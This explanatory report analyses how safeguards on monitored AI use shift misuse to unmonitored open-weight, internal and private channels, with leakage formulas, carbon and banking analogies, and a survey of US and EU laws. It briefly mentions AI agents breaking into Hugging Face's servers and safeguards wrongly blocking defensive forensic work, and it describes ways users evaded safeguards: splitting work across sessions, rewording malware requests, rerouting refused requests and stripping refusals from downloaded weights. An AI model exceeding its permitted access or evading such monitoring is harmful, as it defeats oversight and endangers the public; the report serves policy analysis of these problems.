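# Safety limits on monitored AI use and the shift of activity to unmonitored channels

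## Limits on observed AI use and the channels they do not see

AI developers and the governments that regulate them limit what people may do with AI systems. A developer may refuse to help with weapons, close the accounts of people who break its rules, or hold back a new model until it passes safety tests. Many of these limits depend on someone monitoring use. They work on a company's own chatbot and on its application programming interface (API), through which other firms' software sends requests to a model, because every request passes through the company's computers. But people also use AI inside the companies that build it, under private contracts, and on models that anyone can download, where the party that set the limit often cannot see what they do. If activity moves to those places, a limit can appear to succeed while the amount of harm stays about the same.

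In this invented example, a provider handles 100 million requests a month, and its filters flag 200,000 of them (0.2%) as harmful. Some months after the provider tightens its safeguards, the share is 0.1%. People also send another 300,000 harmful requests a month to AI systems the provider can't monitor. The lower share alone doesn't show how far harm in the world has fallen. The table gives five different scenarios that would each halve the share.

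| What happened | Requests to the provider | Requests its filters flag | Harmful share | Harmful requests everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 100 million | 200,000 | 0.2% | 500,000 |
| Half of the harmful requests stop | 100 million | 100,000 | 0.1% | 400,000 |
| Half move to a model that people run themselves | 100 million | 100,000 | 0.1% | 500,000 |
| Half stay, in a disguise that the filters miss | 100 million | 100,000 | 0.1% | 500,000 |
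| Ordinary use doubles and harmful use stays the same | 200 million | 200,000 | 0.1% | 500,000 |
| Half stop, while newcomers with no link to the provider send 100,000 harmful requests elsewhere | 100 million | 100,000 | 0.1% | 500,000 |

The total falls in only one of the five histories. It falls by just a fifth there because the provider received only 40% of the harmful requests to begin with. That 40% is the *coverage* of the provider's target, meaning the share of all relevant AI activity that the target counts. A provider cannot work out its coverage from its own logs, since the denominator includes requests it never received. Even the last column measures the number of requests rather than the harm they cause, and one request about a virus may matter more than ten thousand about phishing emails.

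### What a provider can see and do

A provider that runs a model on its own servers receives the text of each request and generates the reply. It also knows which account sent the request and how many others that account has sent. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may include prompts, responses and the verdicts of classifiers (programs that sort requests by type). Stored records matter because a single request often looks innocent. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group split the work over many sessions so that no single session revealed its purpose. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that a company has to compare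 data across time and accounts to detect misuse.

A provider that suspects misuse can refuse or block the request, hand it to a weaker model, ban the account, and warn others. In May 2026 a classifier at Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The applicants looked like civilians but planned the work at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated further, banned the accounts it could link to the request, and passed its findings to other AI companies and government authorities.

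Providers publish counts of some of this activity. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025 in its January edition, and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 in its July edition. This almost eightfold rise does not show that misuse or protection grew by the same factor. The bans cover breaches of the terms of service and use from unsupported countries as well as harmful requests, and the number of accounts is a poor guide to the number of people. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, reached Claude through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts, according to Anthropic, while a single subscriber in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system that covers about 25 million SIM cards.

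All these powers depend on the model running on the provider's computers. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download and run on their own or rented hardware. After the download, the developer receives no requests and has no account to close. As Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, the developer cannot observe use, trace abuse to its source or withdraw the model, and fixes reach only users who choose to install them. The downloaded model keeps its training to refuse harmful requests, but a user can undo that training with a small number of harmful examples. Some of these writers work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, which makes the concession more credible.

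Modified models are easy to find. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 under the search term "abliterated", which means that someone has removed the model's refusals, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. That count of uploads does not show how many people run the models or what they use them for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards. The largest models also need expensive hardware, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk from frontier models to come mostly from well-resourced groups. However, one such group can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the modified version for everyone else.

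Closed models, which run only on their provider's terms, differ from open-weight models in degree. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's paid retraining service. But a customer who does this has to give the provider the training data, and the provider can close the customer's account.

### Internal, private and open-weight use

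*Observed use* is AI use whose content or volume is visible to the party that sets or enforces a limit. An *unobserved channel* is any way of running AI that this party cannot see, whether internal, private or open-weight.

*Internal deployment* is a developer's use of its own model for its own work, whether or not it has released the model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower definition that covers only systems nobody outside the company can use. One of its examples is Google, which was already using AI to write more than a quarter of its new code in 2024. The company may log every such request and so be able to check the use against its own rules, but an outside authority has no comparable view. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still calls for research into building secure infrastructure that would alert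 authorities when an internal deployment crosses a regulatory threshold.

*Private deployment* is use by a customer under terms, or on hardware, that keep the content from the developer. The usual example is a contract for zero data retention, under which the provider answers requests without storing them. Even under such a contract, OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material. Resale through a cloud company can also keep content from the developer, as it did on Amazon Bedrock, a service through which businesses rent models from several developers. In June 2026 Anthropic began to require at least 30 days of storage for its most capable models on every platform, including Bedrock. InfoQ (2026) reports that with every earlier Claude model on Bedrock, the customer's data stayed with Amazon and Anthropic never saw it. Many firms in regulated industries found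 the storage requirement hard to accept, and Anthropic has since designed an alternative with them that is meant to combine the privacy of zero retention with monitoring over time. A change in contract terms could therefore move traffic in or out of the developer's view even if the customers and the kind of work stayed the same.

Safeguards on closed models can push legitimate users, as well as criminals, to open-weight models. When OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face staff tried to reverse-engineer the attack with closed models, including Claude Opus and Claude Fable. The safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, according to CBS News, so the investigators switched to open-weight models.

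Some open-weight use can also be observed. Many users rent hardware or pay a hosting firm to run the model, and the provider knows who the customer is and how much computing they buy. Depending on its terms, it may also be able to read the requests. The original developer sees none of this. Visibility also depends on the kind of limit. Anthropic charges for Claude Fable 5 by the token (a fragment of a word), and a company that bills this way has to count tokens even when it keeps no text. It can therefore see whether a customer with zero retention exceeds a limit on volume, but mostly cannot see whether that customer breaks a limit on harmful content.

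### Caps, shares and release conditions

A *target* is a limit or goal for a measured quantity. Examples are a cap on AI use, a maximum share of harmful requests in the traffic, and a condition that a model must meet before release.

*The Open-Weight Paradox*, as part of its case against restricting access to open weights, lists several defences against large-scale biological and cyber misuse. They include caps on computing for "unattested" workloads, meaning jobs for which the chip has not certified what software it is running. Such a cap would act on the hardware, so in principle it could reach downloaded models, whose use a company's API meter does not measure. But because it would limit the quantity of computing regardless of purpose, it would also hold back large harmless jobs and let small harmful ones through. The scheme is a proposal and has not been tried.

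A limit on the harmful share of traffic, though it looks closer to what people care about, can be met by adding harmless traffic as well as by reducing harmful traffic. The measured share also depends on how strict the provider's filter is. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, Claude Fable 5 passes certain questions on cyber security, biology or chemistry to an older model, and Anthropic says this happens in under 5% of sessions. That figure would include any false alarms, and Anthropic could lower it by making the filter less strict. A share also doesn't give more weight to the requests that matter most. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity that it associated with institutions of adversarial states, it found roughly 35 distinct research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The few with possible military uses would barely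 change any percentage of total traffic.

A condition on release applies before the developer gives up control of the model, so it is the only one of these targets that a developer can on its own apply to downloaded models. Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones. Green models are released in full, yellow ones in stages or to approved users, and red ones only after the developer has reassessed them. They give the release of GLM-5.3 as an example, in which selected security partners tested the model first, wider access through an API came next, and the weights followed only after the safety evaluations were complete.

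*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the middle stage, hosted access, as a way to observe real misuse before the weights are public. It suggests that the developer should let customers retrain the hosted model as they like, because malicious users with no restrictions to evade would have little reason to hide what they are doing. That seems right for impatient or careless users, but someone with more to lose could wait to download the weights, so the misuse the developer observes probably understates the worst uses.

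A release is also irreversible, and each release decision covers only one model. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over a series of releases, even if each increase looks acceptable at the time.

### Leakage, independent growth and missed detection

*Leakage* is the part of a rise in unobserved activity that was caused by a limit on observed use. Dividing it by the fall in observed activity gives the leakage rate. Activity in an unobserved channel may also rise after a limit for other reasons, so measuring leakage requires knowing what would have happened without the limit. The opening table does not show this, because its figures are the same in every column whether users move elsewhere or newcomers turn up there.

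In at least one case, the safeguards plainly caused activity to move elsewhere. Behind the blocked chikungunya request, Anthropic found a platform that resold access to AI models to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service. Its developers knew that Claude's refusals annoyed their customers, so they built a fallback that sent refused requests to a competitor's model. After the bans of May 2026, the operator was back within days. The platform then began to route biology requests to more permissive models, and its developers wrote a test that failed if a request of the kind Claude normally rejects reached Claude at all. The rerouting would also have improved Anthropic's statistics, because Anthropic cannot count harmful requests it never receives. The evidence comes from Anthropic alone, which withheld the names of the institutions and countries, so outsiders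 cannot check it. The competitor could presumably still see the requests that Anthropic no longer received.

Leakage is not always harmful. The investigators at Hugging Face moved to open-weight models because of a safeguard, which fully qualifies as leakage, but their work was defensive. A limit can also reduce harm without driving anyone off the platform. A researcher who was planning experiments on bird flu in mammals kept using Claude for weeks, but the classifiers on the stronger models confined the work to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the weakest models available. Anthropic judges that these two models gave mainly clerical help.

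*Independent growth* is the rise in unobserved use that would have happened anyway. People choose open-weight models because they cost less, run without an internet connection, or adapt more easily to a language that the large companies neglect. Some of the actors in the threat report had similar reasons, or at least had alternatives in place before a ban. The Malian surveillance platform ran on local models on the customer's premises, so the ban stopped its builder from using Claude for further design work but left the platform running. A Chinese researcher who was writing software to plan attacks on air defences ran a self-hosted model alongside Claude during the project. Because these alternatives already existed, a ban itself cannot have caused them. The actors may have set them up because they expected a ban, which would make part of this use leakage, but the published accounts do not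 show whether they did.

In *missed detection*, the misuse stays on the platform, but the provider stops recognising it or never did. One Iranian malware developer had nine out of ten openly malicious requests refused, but got further by breaking the work into small web-development tasks that looked harmless. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played the human matches, producing about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The model's instructions resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and Anthropic found that the deception was not visible in any single exchange. A filter that judges exchanges one at a time would have counted those messages as harmless, so the fraud would have lowered the measured share of harmful traffic.

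Of the three, a provider can hope to measure only missed detection with its own data. If it still has its old logs, it can run a newer classifier over them and see how many harmful requests the earlier classifier let through.

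## Theory: when a limit on observed use lowers total harm

A limit on observed use can leak and still be worth having, as long as it prevents more harm than reappears elsewhere. Written as a formula, the leakage rate is:

L = (rise in unobserved activity that the limit causes) / (fall in observed activity)

Let h_o be the harm that one unit of observed activity does, and h_u the harm that one unit of unobserved activity does. A limit that removes R units from the observed channel prevents harm of h_o × R there. Out of view, L × R units reappear and do harm of h_u × L × R. Total harm therefore changes by

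R × (h_u × L − h_o)

which is a fall only if L is below h_o/h_u. The size of the limit, R, affects how much total harm changes but not the direction. Unless it also changes L, a stricter version of a limit that backfires will backfire more.

Suppose a limit removes 20 units of observed use and 8 of them reappear unobserved elsewhere, so that L is 0.4. If a unit does the same harm in both places, total harm falls by the harm of 12 units. If an unobserved unit does three times as much harm, the 8 units do as much harm as 24 observed ones, and total harm rises by the harm of 4 observed units. Total harm is unchanged when h_u is 2.5 times h_o. The table gives the change in total harm for other values when a limit removes 20 units, measured in multiples of the harm of one observed unit.

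| Leakage rate | Units that reappear | Unobserved use half as harmful | Equally harmful | Three times as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | −19 | −18 | −14 |
| 0.4 | 8 | −16 | −12 | +4 |
| 0.75 | 15 | −12.5 | −5 | +25 |
| 1 | 20 | −10 | 0 | +40 |

L can also exceed 1. A group that loses its account may set up its own server, where each extra request costs almost nothing, and send more requests than it did before.

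A target for the harmful share of a provider's traffic does not account for requests that move to other systems or the harm they do there. Suppose a provider handles a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. It tightens its filters and loses 600 of the harmful requests, but users send 450 of those to other systems. The provider now counts 400 harmful requests in 999,400, so the share it reports has fallen from 0.1% to 0.04%, or by about 60%. Including the requests that moved, the number of harmful requests has fallen from 1,000 to 850, or by 15%. L is 0.75 here, so total harm would rise if an unobserved request did more than a third more harm than an observed one, even though the provider would still report a 60% improvement.

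When harmful requests are a small part of traffic, the true fall is roughly the reported fall multiplied by (1 − L × h_u/h_o). Low coverage makes the fall an even smaller share of the total. With the 40% coverage in the opening example, a drop of 150 is only 6% of the total.

The two harm figures have to describe the activity that moves, because an average over all users can mislead. Suppose 18 of the 20 units came from casual users who give up, and 2 from a skilled group that continues elsewhere. L is then only 0.1. But if each of the group's units does 20 times the harm of a casual one, the limit removes 90% of the activity and less than a third of the harm (18 of 58 units). The formula also ignores legitimate work that the limit prevents, and any harm that the limit avoids by making the remaining use safer, as when a provider restricts a suspicious user to a weak model.

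### How activity leaves the observed channel

Users can switch to another system, but for most businesses this costs more than the difference in price suggests. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), which examines two Chinese open-weight releases, notes that customers keep paying several times the price of an open model, and takes this as a sign of high switching costs. Some US firms have nevertheless moved work to Chinese models to save money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a theoretical paper, suggests that a firm might stay because it has built its systems around one model, or because a rival provider lacks the computing capacity to take on another client cheaply. These frictions lower L for ordinary customers. But someone whose requests the provider refuses gets no help at all unless they switch, so price probably matters less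 to them than whether the other model can do the job.

Effort and legal risk also affect how much use shifts to unobserved channels. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that their staff were using public AI tools against the rules. For the employer, those tools are the unobserved channel, and an employee can reach them in seconds at little legal risk. The survey doesn't give a leakage rate, because it counts organisations with any suspected or evidenced use rather than measuring how much use the rules displaced. Even criminal penalties don't stop everyone. The same paper describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of export-controlled Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before the US Department of Justice broke it up.

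*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restrictions would push less activity into unmonitored channels if they came with a governed alternative, such as a monitored cloud service with subsidised access. It concedes that people who specifically want to avoid oversight would still leave. It gives no measured rate for this shift, so its claim that restrictions tend to reduce visibility more than they reduce risk is an argument about what is likely.

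L also changes over time, as people find substitutes. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this for a developer that restricts access to a powerful system. Each group of users finds an adequate substitute at a random time, with a constant chance per unit of time. A group may have several routes to a substitute, such as stealing the model, buying resold access or waiting for a foreign release, and the rates for these routes add up. In the baseline, skilled attackers find a substitute at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70, so they wait an average of 1.05 and 1.43 years respectively.

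Commey chose these rates as assumptions for the model, not as forecasts. With them, 61% of skilled attackers would have a substitute after one year and 85% after two, compared with 50% and 75% of defenders. If everyone who found a substitute returned to their old level of activity, these percentages would be the two groups' leakage rates. Opportunistic attackers usually have much poorer access to substitutes, so L could stay near zero for them. A limit can therefore stop casual misuse almost completely while only delaying skilled attackers, and it may delay defenders even longer.

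Developers can respond to a limit by keeping a model inside the company. This takes little effort, and staff have the same model that customers would have had, but the developer gives up the revenue from selling it. Developers therefore have more reason to keep a model internal if it speeds up their own research than if its value lies mainly in sales. Legal risk is low if the rule applies only to released models, and higher if the developer must also report internal use. Requests from outside customers would not turn into internal requests one for one, but the chips that no longer serve customers can run the company's own jobs, so L could still be large if activity is measured in computing power.

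Customers can also move to private terms. They keep the same model and much of the same software, and the main obstacles are negotiation, a possible price premium and the provider's eligibility checks. L might be close to 1 for a large company, while an individual with a credit card usually can't sign such a contract. A provider can keep L low among the people it worries about most by reserving private terms for customers it has vetted, but it loses that protection if it offers the terms widely to win business.

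Some use can drop out of the observed total without moving to another channel. If a limit exempts testing, a company can describe ordinary work as a test. The same people continue to do the same work on the same model, so h_u equals h_o, and if all the limited use were relabelled, L would equal 1 and the limit would not reduce harm. The extent of relabelling depends on how narrowly the rule defines a test, how often someone inspects the records, and what the company stands to lose by giving a false description, not on price or quality.

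Finally, another developer can copy a capability into an open-weight model, for example by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A provider can make copying slower and more expensive by closing accounts that collect outputs in bulk, but refusing users increases the demand for a copy. The price of a copy, its quality, and the legal risk of making it all affect L, though legal risk may matter little if the copying lab is in a country that won't enforce the provider's terms. This mechanism is the most likely to push L above 1, because a single copy can serve any number of users, including people who never had an account with the original provider. It is also the hardest to attribute to the limit, because if the other developer would have made the copy anyway, the use that follows is independent growth and doesn't belong in L.

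### Harm per unit in unobserved use

A provider that refuses most harmful requests has already made h_o small. If it refuses nine out of ten, a harmful request does on average a tenth of the harm it would do if the provider always answered. If the unmonitored alternative is an equally capable model that always answers, h_u is ten times h_o, and driving senders away increases harm at any leakage rate above 0.1. In practice people reword refused requests and try again, so the true ratio is probably smaller. Still, the better a provider's refusals are, the less it gains by driving away the people it refuses.

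Other differences make unobserved use more dangerous. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that anyone who has a model can easily switch off the input and output filters its developer published with it. Users can also remove the model's refusals and train new harmful abilities into it. Hosted services can mark their output as AI-generated, but Tse and colleagues point out that people who run a model locally can leave such marks out. Open-weight models may also increase harm in the observed channel, because attackers may be able to study them to find weaknesses in similar closed models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

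However, the model that the user moves to is often worse, which lowers h_u by an amount that depends on the task. Commey counts something as a substitute only if it is adequate for a particular purpose, and gives the example of a model that can find software vulnerabilities but cannot carry out a whole intrusion by itself. An older open-weight model may write a phishing email as well as the best closed one, in which case the quality gap offers no protection. For a task that only the newest models can do, h_u might be close to zero, but only until open-weight models catch up. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts their lag behind the leading closed models at only several months.

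Default safeguards may help even though skilled users can remove them. Commey represents them with two numbers, one for the casual misuse they deter and one for the inconvenience they cause legitimate users. This seems fair, and it means h_u can be below h_o for casual users and far above it for experts.

These considerations do not settle which figure is larger. Commey's fuller calculation compares four policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, open release with safeguards, and open release with minimal restrictions. It tries 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs in each of three sets of ranges. Every policy is best for some combination, and how often each is best depends strongly on the ranges Commey allows. Measuring the inputs would do more to settle the question than building a more elaborate model.

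When misuse leaves a platform that someone monitors, it also takes with it information that the provider could have used to protect others, as Anthropic did with its warnings after the chikungunya case. Let w be the harm elsewhere that a provider would have prevented, per unit of misuse, by keeping that misuse in view. The limit then lowers total harm only if

L < h_o / (h_u + w)

In the earlier case, the limit removes 20 units of observed use and 8 reappear unobserved. If an unobserved unit does twice the harm of an observed one, then without w the limit prevents 20 units of harm and causes 16, a net gain of 4. If w is 0.5, meaning each of the 8 units would also have provided a warning worth half a unit of harm, the net gain is zero.

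It is unclear how large w is in practice. It is zero for misuse that the provider never notices, and small when the provider notices but tells nobody. A ban doesn't always lose the information, because the provider can investigate before banning. But a provider that refuses or bans quickly to improve its published figures may miss the chance to learn who else is involved.

### A game about openness rules

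Regulation can also change how many open-weight models developers release, which affects how much unobserved use is possible. The EU AI Act exempts open-source models from certain disclosure and documentation duties. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory to study how developers respond to such an exemption.

The game has two players. A *generalist* owns a general-purpose model with performance α₀, and a *specialist* can adapt it to a particular field and raise its performance to α₁. Before they start, a regulator sets an openness threshold θ between 0 and 1 and a penalty p for any developer whose model is less open than that. The regulator makes no further decisions. The two players then bargain over δ, the generalist's share of the revenue from closed use. Next, the generalist chooses how open to make the model,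 from 0 (no release) to 1 (every component public, with no restrictions on use). Finally, the specialist decides how much to invest.

Revenue equals the final performance of the model. The generalist earns its share δ of revenue from a closed model and pays to run the servers. It earns only a reputational benefit, ε, from an open model and pays for documentation and release. Openness makes adaptation cheaper for the specialist, but the specialist then pays the running costs. Qiu and colleagues solve the game backwards, first finding the specialist's best response to each level of openness and then the level that gives the generalist the highest payoff.

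Without regulation, developers of strong models generally keep them closed, since subscriptions and licences bring in more than a good reputation. With regulation, the generalist is indifferent between staying closed and just meeting the threshold when

p = θ × (δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c) × α₁

where c is the running cost per unit of performance. If the penalty is smaller than this, the generalist pays it and stays closed. To see how large it must be, take two constants from one of the paper's plotted examples (ε = 0.15 and c = 0.01), a model with performance 1 that the specialist barely improves, and a bargain that gives the generalist nearly all the closed revenue. The formula then gives p = 1.84 × θ. A threshold halfway up the scale needs a penalty of 0.92, or almost the whole revenue of the model.

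The outcome depends on the strength of the original model and the size of the penalty. If the penalty is too small for the threshold, the generalist and the specialist both lose money and the model becomes no more open. If the model is weak, a well-chosen rule can leave both better off, because the specialist improves an opened model enough to increase the revenue they share. If the model is strong, an effective rule opens it and raises its final performance, but the specialist gains at the generalist's expense. A demanding threshold with a heavy penalty can also make the generalist withdraw the model from the market. A withdrawn model earns nothing for either player in the game, though a real developer could keep using it internally.

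Qiu and colleagues' game counts greater openness and better performance as good in themselves. It doesn't include misuse, monitoring or users who switch between channels, so it can't produce a leakage rate. Its rule also penalises closed models, whereas most proposals to limit misuse would restrict open ones. A regulator worried about misuse would have to interpret the results differently, because a rule that succeeds in making models more open also enlarges a channel that the developer can't observe. They acknowledge that a regulator must consider safety risks and that their two-player setting leaves out competition among several developers. The specific cost and revenue formulas also limit the results. The game does show that the same rule can open one model, leave a second closed and drive a third off the market.

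*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) applies a similar game to investment in safety. It proves that whenever the two players share revenue and effort, some minimum safety standard would make the final product less safe than having no standard. One player may change its investment even if the standard is lower than what the regulated player would have done voluntarily. The proof doesn't show how often real standards fall in the harmful range, but it shows that a limit can fail even if L is zero, because nobody in this game leaves for another channel.

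### Leakage from carbon and bank rules

Economists have studied leakage in other fields for much longer. When some countries charge for carbon emissions and others do not, factories may move or lose sales to foreign competitors, and emissions rise abroad. *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2013) combined 310 estimates from 25 modelling studies. The studies all use the same ratio as L, here the rise in emissions outside the countries with a climate policy divided by the fall inside them. Typical estimates run from 5% to 25%, with a mean of 14%. The mean falls to 6% with a charge on the carbon content of imports.

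These are predictions from economic models. Branger and Quirion found no statistical study of actual trade that had detected leakage. A later review, *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026), covers schemes in which firms trade permits to emit. The modelled leakage rates there range from −8.25% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. (A negative rate means that emissions outside the scheme also fall, for instance because cleaner technology spreads.) Observed evidence is mixed. Chen and colleagues find no significant effect when they pool three studies of international trade, but four studies of investment find that firms shift it to places outside the schemes. The trade result may partly reflect weak limits, since most of the studies cover years when the EU gave vulnerable industries many of their permits for free.

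Two patterns in the carbon research plausibly apply to AI too. Chen and colleagues find that modelled leakage falls by 4.7 percentage points for every additional 10% of world emissions that a scheme covers. If more AI providers enforced the same limit, a refused user would have fewer places to go, although the limit could not be extended to models that people have already downloaded. Leakage also appears to be high for electricity, which is the same product whoever generates it, and the rate is 45% in one model of California's scheme. By analogy, L should be highest for tasks that many AI models do equally well.

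Data from British bank regulation provide a better measurement because they record what lenders did. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with capital, such as shareholders' money, which can absorb losses. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, used the fact that the UK regulator set a separate minimum for each bank and changed it from time to time. Between 1998 and 2007, these minimums ranged from 8% to 23% of a bank's assets, weighted by risk. The data cover 104 banks under these rules and 173 UK branches of foreign banks, which answered to regulators in their home countries.

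The regulator set each bank's minimum capital requirement mainly on the basis of the bank's organisation and internal systems, so changes in the requirement were largely unrelated to changes in the quality of the bank's loans. This made the changes close to an experiment. For each foreign branch, Aiyar and colleagues built a comparison group of regulated banks that lent to the same industries. They isolated the change in the group's lending caused by the capital rules and measured how the branch responded. When the rules cut the growth of regulated lending by 1%, lending growth at the branches rose by about 3%.

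The leakage rate was far below 300% because the branches were much smaller than the regulated banks. The average branch lent £630 million a quarter, compared with £9.5 billion for the average regulated bank (a ratio of 0.066), though there were 1.66 times as many branches. Multiplying 3.0 by 0.066 and 1.66 gives a leakage rate of 32.9%. Aiyar and colleagues consider this a likely lower bound, because companies could also borrow directly from abroad or sell bonds.

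Some banking groups had both a regulated subsidiary and an unregulated branch in the UK. In a preliminary analysis, lending shifted from the subsidiary to the branch when the rules tightened, and this shift was stronger than the shift between unrelated banks. AI developers are in a similar position, since one company can serve a model to the public, offer it on private terms and run it internally. If they behave like the banks, leakage within a company may be larger than leakage between competitors.

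At the 14% rate from the older carbon models, unobserved AI use would have to be about seven times as harmful as observed use to cancel the benefit of a limit, and at the banking rate, three times as harmful. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a factory emits it, so h_u equals h_o and any leakage rate below 100% leaves a benefit. The harm from an AI request isn't constant in this way. Neither rate is a sound estimate of L for AI, either, because banks and factories need money, staff and time to take over a competitor's business, whereas anyone can copy a set of weights at almost no cost. Chips, electricity and skill still limit how much unobserved AI people can run, but the supply can probably grow faster than a steel industry.

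The foreign branches also reported their lending to the Bank of England, although the capital rules did not cover them. Without those reports, Aiyar and colleagues could not have calculated the rise in unregulated lending. There is no comparable figure for unmonitored AI use, and some of the people involved are trying to hide it. The British regulator also made 132 changes to its requirements, at different times for different banks, which gave the researchers many comparisons. An AI provider usually changes its safeguards for all its users at once, often on the day it launches a new model, so it is hard to know what users would have done otherwise. Sudden losses of access in a single country, like Italy's loss of ChatGPT in 2023, come closer to the conditions of the banking study.

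## Laws and company policies: which AI use they count

Foreign bank branches in Britain had to report their lending even though the capital rules did not apply to them. AI companies have only recently faced similar requirements for the models they use themselves. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed in December and takes effect in January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, have applied since August 2025.

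*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares these laws as they stood in January 2026. The table lists the main duties.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | Making a new frontier model available to a third party | The same | Placing a model on the EU market |
| Internal use | Counts, with extra duties once it is "extensive" | The same, for models with a link to New York | Probably counts in many cases, but lawyers disagree |
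| Open-weight release | Appears to count as making the model available | The same | Counts, with lighter duties unless the model carries systemic risk |
| What the regulator receives | Quarterly risk summaries; serious incidents within 15 days | Registration; quarterly risk summaries; serious incidents within 72 hours | Detailed reports on marketed models; mostly general documents on internal ones; serious incidents |

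Under these duties, a regulator learns what risks a company sees in its internal AI use and what has gone wrong, but not how many requests its staff send or how much computing power those requests take.

### California and New York

The two state laws have nearly identical wording. Both require a developer to publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model (one of the most advanced). They define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer doesn't have to publish this report for a model that stays inside the company.

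Large frontier developers have other duties for internal use. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess the risk of a catastrophe from their own use of a model, including the risk that the model gets around human oversight. They must review these assessments when they decide to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". They must also send the regulator a confidential summary every quarter and note any link to internal use in their incident reports.

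Suppose a company's staff send ten times as many requests to an unreleased model in June as in March. If the company judges that the risk has not changed, its two quarterly summaries could be almost identical.

Publishing a model's weights makes the model available to third parties, so under the laws' definition an open-weight release should require the same transparency report as a new chatbot. That duty applies only once, at release. Someone who later removes the model's refusals on a rented server is not a large frontier developer and does not have to report to the state under these provisions. The original developer has to report serious incidents, but it can only report those it hears about.

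New York also requires large developers to register with an office in its Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew the registration every two years. The regulator therefore has a list of companies, but not of the models they run internally. California has no register, but unlike New York, it requires an anonymous channel through which certain employees can raise concerns. Both states give companies 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

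### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

Under EU law, a company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model in the EU for distribution or use as part of a business, whether or not anyone pays. *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a guide by the law firm Bird & Bird, lists examples from the European Commission's guidelines, including API access and uploading a model to a public repository for direct download, so an open-weight release counts.

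A provider's duties depend on its model's licence and capabilities. As Uuk (2026) explains in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, every provider must normally write technical documentation, inform the firms that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence need only the copyright policy and the training summary. This exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. Providers of these models must also test them for dangerous behaviour, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack, whether the weights are open or closed.

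The strongest open-weight models are not exempt from safety testing. Providers find it harder to report incidents once the weights are public, because they have to wait for a victim, a journalist or a hosting firm to tell them what happened.

Companies can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories write a detailed report on each systemic-risk model they place on the market, including test results and a description of the model's capabilities. According to Kwon and Casper, for models that stay inside the company, regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety processes. The duty to report serious incidents covers a model's whole life, including the time before release.

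### Three gaps in the treatment of internal use

Kwon and Casper argue that these laws only partly cover internal use because their scope is unclear, models are assessed at times that may not match how they change, and regulators lack the information to enforce the laws.

The scope is unclear mainly because nobody has defined the important terms. Neither state law specifies whether "extensive" internal use depends on the number of hours, the number of staff or how much the company relies on the results. Research is also hard to separate from ordinary use. An AI system that writes code for its successor is doing both commercial work and research. If a law exempts research and defines it broadly, a company can classify most of its internal use as research.

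The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require all covered developers to hand over code, training data and weights when the government asks. Its main sanction is a ban on deployment without compliance. But the bill defines deployment narrowly, as giving access outside the developer's custody, so the ban has no effect on a company that never intended to release the model.

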